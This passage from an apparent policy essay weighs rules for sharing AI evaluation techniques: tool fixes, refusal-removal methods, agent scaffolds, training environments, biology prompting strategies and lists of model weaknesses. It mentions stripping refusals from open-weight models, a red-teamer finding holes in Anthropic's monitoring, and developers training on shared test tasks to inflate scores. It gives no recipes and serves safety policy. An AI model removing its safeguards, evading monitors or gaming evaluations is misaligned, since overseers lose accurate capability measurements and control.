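| Prompting strategy specific to biology | Withhold | Evaluator | For testing | Share | Depends on the strategy | Share later |
| List of a model's remaining weaknesses | Share | Share | For testing | Share | Share if the model is on sale | Share after release |

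The recipient, purpose and delay rules give nearly the same answer in every row because they attach a condition to sharing rather than sort techniques into safe and unsafe ones. They therefore depend on someone enforcing that condition. The generality and novelty rules do sort techniques, but applying them requires facts that developers often lack.

In the tool-formatting case, a model keeps failing because it writes its file edits in a form that the scaffold can't read, and an engineer repairs the tool. The proposed line treats the repair as a method and withholds it. This protects almost nothing, and a rival whose testers missed the bug will report a score that is too low. The generality rule does no better, because it withholds repairs for errors that many models make, which other safety teams need most, and shares repairs for one model's quirks, which are useless to everyone else. The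 novelty rule sensibly allows the repair to be shared, since rivals would probably have fixed a spurious failure like this one themselves.

CAISI's arrangement largely avoids the question of how to remove refusals, because a developer that hands over a model without its safeguards doesn't have to explain how it removed them. This works when the developer cooperates, but a rival testing the public version has to get past the refusals itself. The general technique is well known and earns little money, so a line based on novelty or purpose would allow sharing it. The detailed recipe and training data could help attackers, which is why Wallace and colleagues published only an outline for gpt-oss. A delay would keep the technique from rivals while they need it for testing, and it wouldn't make a recipe for an open-weight model safe to release, because the recipe stays dangerous as long as people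 can download the model. The generality rule gives no clear answer because it depends on the word "everywhere", and the technique works on many models and in every dangerous subject but does little for ordinary work.

The proposed line works best for a general agent scaffold, because rivals could use the scaffold to improve their products. The generality rule would also keep it private. Under the novelty rule, companies could exchange a list of the standard steps they had tried, much like the British institute's checklist, since every developer knows that an agent should keep notes and check its work. They would keep the settings that took months to find. The purpose rule carries the most risk here, because product teams have the most to gain from breaking it. An evaluator could run the scaffold without giving it to anyone, but the developer would have to send a new version after every significant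 change.

An environment is a simulated setting, such as a mock company network, in which an agent attempts a task and a program scores the result. Developers build environments to measure models, but the score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a rival can use a shared environment to train its own model. The proposed line doesn't settle whether to share environments, because an environment is neither a result about one model nor quite a technique. Christiano would have shared test tasks. The generality rule works badly here because it allows developers to share an environment for one dangerous domain, where nobody wants rivals to train a more capable model.

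Having an evaluator keep the environment and run every company's model in it solves most of this. Under the purpose rule, the evaluator could instead share some tasks and hide others. If a model solved 80% of the shared tasks but only 50% of equally hard hidden ones, its developer had probably trained on the shared ones. That check would catch memorised answers better than a general improvement in hacking, which would raise both scores. Releasing an environment after the evaluator has replaced it protects the current test, but models can still learn hacking from the old one.

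Sharing a prompting strategy specific to biology may do little harm to a developer's business but still endanger the public. The generality rule lets developers share it because it helps in only one domain and does little for rivals' main products, but a leak may help attackers. The novelty rule handles this well if "others" includes attackers as well as competitors. If an amateur would think of telling the model to answer as an experienced scientist, every safety team should test that strategy, and sharing it adds no danger. If specialists needed weeks to find a strategy, few attackers would have found it, and spreading it could create the danger that the test was meant to measure. An evaluator with biosecurity expertise could use such a strategy on each developer's model without circulating it. However, the evaluator could not easily tell the companies which kind of question had produced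 an alarming score, and they might need to know that to build a safeguard.

A list of a model's remaining weaknesses is a finding about one named model, so the proposed line allows developers to share it. That is reasonable if the weakness is that the model loses track of long tasks, but less reasonable if it is a hole in the model's defences. How much detail developers share matters more than which category the information falls into. METR reported in March 2026 that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A rival that hears only this much has reason to check its own monitoring but learns little that would help anyone defeat Anthropic's.

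The result of the novelty rule depends on whether the model has been released. Competitors can find a public model's weaknesses themselves, but nobody outside the company could have compiled the list for an unreleased one, and rivals could tell from that list how much time they have to catch up. By waiting until release to share the list, the company avoids giving away most of this commercial information. The delay rule is also easier to enforce for such a list than for a technique, because everyone can see when a company releases a model.
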